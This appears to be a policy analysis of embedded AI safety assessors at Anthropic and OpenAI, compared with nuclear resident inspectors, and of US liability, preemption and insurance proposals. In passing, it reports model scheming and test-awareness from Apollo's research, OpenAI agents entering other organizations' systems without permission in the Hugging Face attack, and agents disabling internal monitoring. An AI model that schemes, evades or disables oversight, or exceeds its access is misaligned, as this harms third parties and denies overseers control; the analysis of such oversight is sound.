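| What should the public see? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
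| Who should hear about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body, and in future a government agency |

Developers change their models, tools and permissions so often that assessors' findings soon go out of date. If assessors visit once a year, a weakness that appears at a random time will exist for six months on average before an outsider can notice it. With quarterly visits, the average is about six weeks. Assessors who stay can also learn how the company's systems work and check whether fixes worked.

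Surprise visits, which food and drug regulators use, would be a cheaper way to see how a company operates on an ordinary day. But it is hard to surprise an AI company, because assessors need vetting, devices and accounts before they can see much.

Continuous assessors might grow too close to the company, as the NRC feared its resident inspectors would. Charnock et al. suggest rotating them, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before joining a developer. Federal law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. These precautions require a good supply of assessors, and few organizations are now qualified.

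The quarterly reports would include the evidence behind the assessors' conclusions. A developer could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The assessors would tell readers if a redaction mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it planned to adopt.

An assessor with an urgent concern would go first to the senior employee, then to the board. Because both are part of the company being assessed, the paper proposes that particularly serious unresolved concerns go to a government agency as the practice matures. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, reports directly to the regulator.

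### Anthropic lets METR publish without approval

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, privileged legal communications and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the assessors may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share them when the need is strong enough.

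METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the missing text.

These terms are much better for the public than the ones METR and Redwood had accepted at OpenAI that summer, and were apparently hard to negotiate. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

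Confidentiality is a reasonable concern. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they obtained nothing sensitive. METR now keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an assessor with a strict waiting period could be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly.

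Anthropic is planning three levels of access. Assessors on the first level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is on the third, with access similar to an employee's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Requiring approval before publication is easier to defend on this subject than on most, since careless publication might help someone build a weapon. But it could let Anthropic hold back criticism of its safeguards. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

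Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales.

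METR has less of a financial conflict. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it does not accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* explains that METR's funding comes from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments.

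After the October announcement, METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. It had published similar reviews before it had a team in the building, so the new ones are weak evidence of what the new access added.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners. The Federal Reserve's teams have 15 to 20 people, but a nuclear plant has only two resident inspectors, with help from visiting specialists.

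### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length.

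Apollo studies scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing something else. In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer's safety case, its argument that a model is safe, should have to establish. It also called for persistent, deep access so that outsiders could check them. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess whether:

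- training avoided rewarding the model for subverting its developers' intentions;
- the model resists subversion even when strong tests try to elicit it;
- the model has refrained from subversion during internal use;
- someone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Tests alone would not be enough, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo has also warned that scheming can increase during training and then become harder to see, for example if the model learns to describe its plans in innocent-sounding terms. An assessor who saw only the finished model would miss this, so Apollo wants to examine checkpoints and training records. It suggests looking at samples of the training data to limit the risk to trade secrets, since the data is valuable to a rival mainly in bulk.

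Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, a long visit but not the persistent access Apollo asked for. OpenAI has limited the work to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

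Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, using checkpoints, records of the model's behavior and OpenAI's monitoring records. The two have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

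Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will send researchers who study models' inner workings to help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Even an unsuccessful offer of that size makes it harder to treat Goodfire as a disinterested judge of OpenAI.

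### Approved employees and no Slack

The agreements disappointed several people who had taken Altman's promise literally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

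Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A nuclear worker, by contrast, can talk to a resident inspector in private.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a colleague skipped a safety test. Apollo cannot publish this unless it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions, but readers will not learn about the skipped test. The rule does protect OpenAI from having a false rumor published. An engineer who is not on the approved list might never raise the matter, because OpenAI would find out about the conversation.

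The number of approved employees matters too. If three of 200 employees know about a problem and OpenAI approves ten at random, the chance that it approves at least one of the three is about 14%. OpenAI will presumably choose people who know the relevant systems, which should improve the odds, but managers who wanted to avoid criticism could make them worse.

Reading a company's Slack messages would help assessors find out whom to ask. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that Slack also contains personal information and business plans unrelated to safety, and that employees might move sensitive conversations elsewhere if they knew assessors were reading.

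OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a limited trial but a weaker reason to restrict conversations, since a month earlier Anthropic had told its staff to talk freely with METR.

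OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz likewise considers the pledge unfulfilled, though he welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. The Accord's terms are much less demanding, and OpenAI may well have met them.

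### How an assessor differs from a resident inspector

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work under quite different terms, but both depend on the company's consent:

| | Resident inspector | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law and NRC rules | A contract with the developer |
| Who pays | The government, which charges operators fees | Varies; donors fund METR, and developers supply access |
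| Freedom to roam | Equivalent to a regular plant employee's | METR at Anthropic: similar to internal risk staff, with some subjects off limits. Apollo at OpenAI: agreed topics and approved employees |
| Power to stop work | None alone, but the NRC can order a shutdown | No legal power |
| Publication | Public NRC reports every quarter | METR at Anthropic: no company veto, but narrow redactions. Apollo at OpenAI: two reports, with redactions and limits on using employees' statements |
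| Who can end the posting | The NRC | The developer can at least decline to renew the contract |

The assessors have some advantages over resident inspectors. METR and Apollo send specialists in the systems they examine rather than generalists. Assessors can also run their own experiments on a model, whereas a resident inspector mostly watches the operator's tests.

The outside assessors' main disadvantage is that they can't make a company act on a serious finding. If METR concluded that a training run was dangerous, it could warn Anthropic and publish its view, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop. Publicity might be enough to change its decision.

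The developer's control over renewal could also influence a report. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR's donors would still pay its staff, but METR would lose access it cannot get elsewhere, so it might hesitate to report a harsh but uncertain finding. A nuclear operator cannot replace a resident inspector it dislikes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors. Some critics compare this with the conflicts of interest at private accounting firms and argue that only government regulation would solve the problem.

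### Would a liability cap have opened the door further?

Uncapped liability gives a developer a reason to keep assessors out, because their written findings could later help someone sue it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that admits assessors takes a risk that a more secretive rival avoids. The paper recommends a safe harbor in the assessment contract, but this would only stop the developer from suing its assessors over work within the agreed scope, and would not protect the developer from lawsuits by victims.

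Legal risk did not keep assessors out of Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI announced its agreements at about the time California sued it, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company worried mainly about lawsuits might well have postponed the program then.

Liability may still have made OpenAI more cautious about which employees' statements an assessor could publish. But the concern both companies reportedly raised in negotiations was trade secrets, which a liability cap would not have protected. Better rules on redaction and on where assessors can work next would address that concern more directly.

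### What the government can check for itself

The assessors' warnings would have more effect if a government agency had the expertise to evaluate them and the power to act on them. The closest to this is the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since. It has worked with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement.

In July 2025 the center worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The center's staff found two new flaws but at first thought attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with another technique to produce an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Finding the attack took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI, so an inspector trained in only one might have missed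 it.

Outside assessors need timely access as well as expertise. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable technical skill, could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word. If the institute could not get the right version of the model in time, a bigger budget would not have solved the problem, but an official stationed at the company with a legal right of access might have.

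The White House Accord assigns external testing to auditors or evaluators that the companies work with, so it does little to build this capacity in government. If Congress gave the job to CAISSI, it would also have to decide how close the center should be to the White House. A direct line could get urgent warnings to people with the influence to make a company stop, since the leaders of six companies have already signed an accord with the president. But an administration that wants the American industry to stay ahead may not welcome such warnings, a conflict the AEC also faced. Private assessors with the right to publish could offer some protection, because officials would find it harder to ignore a public warning.

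## 2026: the bills offer preemption more than a liability cap

A statute, unlike the assessors' contracts, could limit what AI developers owe to people they harm. Members of Congress and AI companies drafted several federal bills in 2026. The bills' main concession to developers is preemption, which would free developers from some state AI laws. The terms made public so far include no cap on damages. The bills that would have protected developers from lawsuits were state bills.

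### State rules go, lawsuits stay

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. It would leave in place the common law, laws that apply to everyone, and laws on how people deploy and use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Victims could still bring product liability claims, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

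Someone harmed by a model could therefore still sue its developer for the whole loss. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods, warns companies not to assume the draft would simplify product liability or common-law claims.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They would have to report serious safety incidents to CAISSI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might soon die or be badly hurt. They would also have to hire a private, CAISSI-licensed auditor to check whether they followed the plan and whether it was good enough.

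Trahan's office argues that private auditors can adapt faster than a federal regulator. But the developer would hire them, and the draft does not appear to require anyone to work at the company full time.

The draft gives immunity to auditors, not developers. Nobody could sue an auditor over losses from a model it had audited. Without this protection, a small auditing firm might face claims for billions of dollars, and few firms would take the work. But immunity also gives auditors less reason to be thorough, so the quality of audits would depend heavily on how readily CAISSI revoked licenses.

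A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that would total $365 million, which is most of the annual revenue of a company just above the threshold but about 0.02% of Anthropic's reported valuation.

The three-year preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If auditors missed dangerous behavior by AI agents inside the companies, for example, California could not pass a stricter law on AI development until the three years ended. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding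 the states.

Trahan's office replied that the draft would make the best state safety rules national. State attorneys general could help enforce them, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

### OpenAI would let the government test but not block

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the same week. The company wanted Congress to adopt the main requirements of safety laws from California, New York and Illinois, then preempt state laws on the same risks. On liability, it wanted to preserve accountability for severe harms without "blanket safe harbors", which would generally protect companies from lawsuits if they met certain conditions.

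Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this a stance rather than a standard. A law would have to specify whether following the rules made a company immune from liability or only gave it good evidence that it had been careful. The word "blanket" also leaves room for narrower protections.

Under the blueprint, CAISSI would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so models could reach the public without a finished evaluation if CAISSI had too few staff. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead.

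She also questions whether private auditors are necessary. Private auditing makes sense when there are too many companies for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. She is more concerned that preemption could take effect immediately, while the government might need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace state rules.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

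Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give the government the stronger power to block the release of certain unsafe models. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text.

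Their bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. This could increase developers' liability if victims could sue over a breach, or reduce that liability if the federal duty replaced a stricter one under state law. Nobody outside the talks can tell which until there is a text.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft of its own, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in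 Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

These thresholds determine when the government can intervene. They do not limit what victims can claim, and neither CNA nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports any such limit in the draft.

Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who discovered the danger on the first day of a 30-day assessment might therefore not have to report it for another month.

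The thresholds are high. Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not have justified a court order. The bill draws on Anthropic's June policy framework, which seems to have gone further. Khan describes the framework as a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

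The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would give developers some protection from the federal government too, since only the Commerce Department could suspend a model. Anthropic has reason to want this, because in June the Trump administration made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House over the summer. By mid-October, Congress had passed none of these proposals and was out of session until after the elections.

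ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* comes closest to resident inspection. It proposes assigning each company a permanent team of government examiners to review its safety practices, an arrangement modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Other government teams would test the models. Private auditors might join later, but officials would always conduct some examinations themselves. Senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours and would then have to ask a court for more time.

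In return, ARI offers developers very little. A company that met the federal rules would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule, but states could still impose stricter ones.

| Proposal | Relief for developers | Limit on damages | Who examines the company | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Three years without state laws on AI development | None | Private auditors licensed by CAISSI | A court, if the developer breaks the rules |
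| OpenAI's blueprint | No state laws on the same safety risks | None | CAISSI before release, private auditors every year | The evaluators could not |
| Senate talks | State AI laws overridden | None reported | Undecided | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Some state laws overridden, and no suspension by other federal agencies | None reported | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
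| ARI's blueprint | Federal compliance satisfies weaker or equivalent state rules | None | Government examiners, perhaps with private auditors later | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |

### Illinois: a shield for the largest accidents

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, made the most generous offer to developers. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). It covers "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. As Quartz (2026) explains, a developer could not be held liable for these harms if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

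A company that was merely negligent would therefore be protected. If its carelessness caused $900 million of property damage, it could owe the whole amount under ordinary tort law, but it would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. A nuclear operator's liability stops rising at the cap, whereas the AI company's would drop to zero when the accident became a catastrophe. Once damage approached $1 billion, the company would have a financial reason not to contain it.

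The bill also provided little oversight, since its reported conditions require published reports but not an inspector. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for smaller AI accidents, told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because companies would get "near total protection" for meeting a very weak requirement.

OpenAI supported the bill in April, about two months before it opposed blanket safe harbors in its blueprint. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Publishing a report can make a company more careful if someone reads it and can act on it. But the bill would have weakened lawsuits, one of the main ways to act on a report.

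### California drops the reward for certification

California came closer to exchanging oversight for legal protection. An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let private organizations certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified when the harm occurred, unless the developer had acted intentionally. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball, who published his own certification proposal in 2025, helped devise the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

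The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The state could revoke a certifier's authority after a certified model did significant harm, but that would not have helped the people already injured. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill.

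Legislators then weakened the protection in steps. Under a later version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could have proved otherwise. Under the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the full text.

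Suppose an AI model with a clean audit gives a hospital dangerous advice that harms a patient, because its developer ignored a known fault. Under the 2025 version, the audit certificate could have defeated the patient's claim. Under the later presumption, the patient would have had to show that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Under the final law, a jury would consider the audit with the other evidence. A court might well have allowed that without the law, so the law adds little protection for the developer.

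The bill also requires little oversight. State officials have until January 2028 to set criteria for approving expert auditors, and no developer has to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, nevertheless called it a landmark in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It may help create the supply of qualified auditors that several federal drafts would rely on. Its history also suggests that protection from lawsuits is hard to pass, even in exchange for certification.

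### Making it easier to sue

Others want to increase developers' liability. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity and make its developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for largely the same accidents.

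Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly, or use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. The bill does not cap damages. Companies that only use or resell a model would not face strict liability, but victims could still sue them under other laws.

Several developers might share responsibility for one model, for example if one released it and another trained it further. Victims could then collect full damages from any one of them. If an accident cost $100 billion and one of two responsible developers was worth only $10 billion, the victims could collect from the richer one, which could later seek a contribution from the other.

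The bill does not require insurance, so it would not help victims if none of the responsible developers could pay. It also does not provide for inspectors. The thresholds count deaths and property damage over twelve months, so the first victims of a slowly spreading harm might not know for months whether they had to prove negligence.

The Great American AI Act might block part of a state law that declared training frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers could argue that the law specifically regulated AI development. That argument would be weaker for harm that followed a model's release, because states could still regulate deployment. A judge who adopted the same rule would be applying the common law, which the federal draft would not preempt.

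A House Democrat offered a federal alternative in October, a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft and the Institute's bill are evidence that a liability cap would face opposition from people who think developers already pay too little for the risks they create.

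### California sues OpenAI under existing law

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community.

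OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem since the attack (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents once against each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. It might find many more violations, for example by counting misleading statements separately. The more serious threat to OpenAI is that a judge could order it to change how it trains and tests models and to give up profits from the conduct. A nuclear-style cap would not help much against such orders, because it only limits how much victims can be compensated.

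The Great American AI Act's preemption would apparently leave both claims against OpenAI intact, because they rest on laws that apply to any business. OpenAI could still argue that a court order about training amounts to a state regulating AI development. Kerr-McGee made a similar argument in the Silkwood case and lost, because the Supreme Court found that Congress had expected state lawsuits to continue. The draft act states this expectation outright, so the argument would probably fail again.

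Other states have also sued OpenAI. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT's safety included claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states had suits against the company over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

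Bonta's case also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI told his office about the 80 incidents, and the complaint cites the company's October report that agents had disabled internal monitoring. Other developers may decide to write less down. Mandatory reporting, which most of the federal drafts include, would make that harder.

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

Suppose a developer carelessly causes $30 billion of damage and can pay for all of it. With a cap of $16.3 billion, like the one for large nuclear reactors, victims would be left $13.7 billion short unless the government paid the rest. If Congress preempted only state laws on AI development, victims could still claim the full $30 billion. Losing those state laws might make negligence harder to prove, since breaking a safety law is often good evidence of it, but breaking the federal rules could also be evidence. Victims would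 collect nothing only if Congress also preempted tort claims without creating a federal claim.

Preempting state safety rules can make an accident more likely. If a state rule would have cut the yearly chance of a $30 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, losing it adds $15 million a year in expected harm. A developer that expected to pay for that harm would have a reason to follow the rule anyway, but one that couldn't pay damages, or expected victims never to trace the harm to its model, would not. Preemption is therefore most dangerous where liability is weakest, unless federal oversight replaces what the states would have required.

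Developers may ask for preemption more than a liability cap partly because preemption saves them money whether or not they ever have an accident. If a developer spends $20 million a year complying with different state laws, preemption saves it that amount. The cap would be worth $13.7 million a year to a developer that puts the yearly chance of the $30 billion accident at 0.1%, but only $137,000 to one that puts it at one in 100,000. The companies most confident in their own safety therefore have the least reason to bargain for a cap, though they may be the ones that most need inspecting.

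Federal inspection fits more naturally with preemption than with a liability cap. Under preemption, inspectors could do directly what the displaced state rules were meant to do, and developers would remain liable for accidents. Under a cap, inspectors would also have to make up for the weaker threat of lawsuits.

Preemption is politically contentious, however. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a ban on state AI laws. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act may have been partly a response to such concerns, and it would let Congress reconsider. Developers would have to seek renewal around 2029, when CAISSI's authorized funding would run out, whereas the nuclear industry does not have to seek renewal of its cap until 2065. Legislators could demand stricter inspection in return for renewing preemption.

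## Would the nuclear arrangement work for AI developers?

In 2026, developers asked Congress for relief from state laws more than for a liability cap. Congress could still offer them a cap, but the amount of inspection they would accept in return depends on how much they need it.

### What a cap is worth to a developer

General Electric and Westinghouse could hold out for a liability law in 1956 because they had large businesses outside nuclear power. AI developers have gone ahead without such a law. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its IPO in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*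 quotes the warning.

Anthropic would also find it hard to stop training models. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of its cloud contracts are noncancelable, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with these obligations can't credibly threaten to stop until Congress limits its liability. The opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that a company with such commitments will resist any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. If so, inspectors would be more useful, but the company would be less willing to accept them.

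The best argument that developers would accept inspectors in exchange for capped liability is the size of the claims they could face. Insurers that specialize in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These insurers have an incentive to give high estimates because they sell cover, but some people in the industry have also called for a government backstop. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) speculates that AI executives have recently asked for regulation because they fear liability, but it gives no evidence that any of them has sought such a deal.

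Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Trout once gave a $200 billion liability cap as an example. If the developer could pay for all the harm, that cap would save it an average of $800 million a year. If it could pay only $300 billion before going bankrupt, the cap would save it $100 million a year. If victims also had only a one in ten chance of proving their case, the cap would save it $10 million a year.

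Inspectors' salaries would cost a developer little, but delays from inspections could cost a lot. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. A one-week delay to a model that would have raised revenue by 10% would cost Anthropic about $129 million in sales. A developer that values the liability cap at $800 million might accept several such delays, but one that values it at $10 million would not accept any.

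Successful lawsuits would make a liability cap more valuable to developers, and political pressure might too. Some investors in Anthropic worried about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). A developer that expects inspectors anyway has good reason to ask for a cap in return. But a Congress with the votes to impose inspection does not need to offer one, unless the president would not sign the bill without it.

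### Insurers are retreating, but mostly on paper

A developer with enough insurance would have less use for a cap. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. In 1957, nuclear insurers covered each plant for $60 million, about $660 million in today's prices, although several insurers shared that risk. Developers' ordinary policies would not help much in a catastrophe either. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for any one claim.

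Insurers are also reconsidering cover for businesses that use AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

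That number overstates the retreat, because an insurer can file an exclusion and never use it. AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested, as quoted by aicentral in *The coverage gap*. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to switch insurers if theirs excludes AI.

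If AI exclusions in insurance policies spread, they could increase the pressure on developers to pay for losses. Suppose an AI system sends a delivery truck down a closed road and someone dies. If the delivery company's policy excludes AI, the victim's family has more reason to sue the developer, and the company has more reason to insist on a contract that makes the developer share such losses.

Insurers are most afraid of one fault causing many claims at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon as saying that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. If the same model cost 10,000 businesses $5 million each, they would lose $50 billion in total. Capping developers' liability would not solve this, because insurers would still have to pay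 under the businesses' own policies. It would help insurers more to channel all the claims to the developer's policy, as nuclear law channels payment to the reactor's fund.

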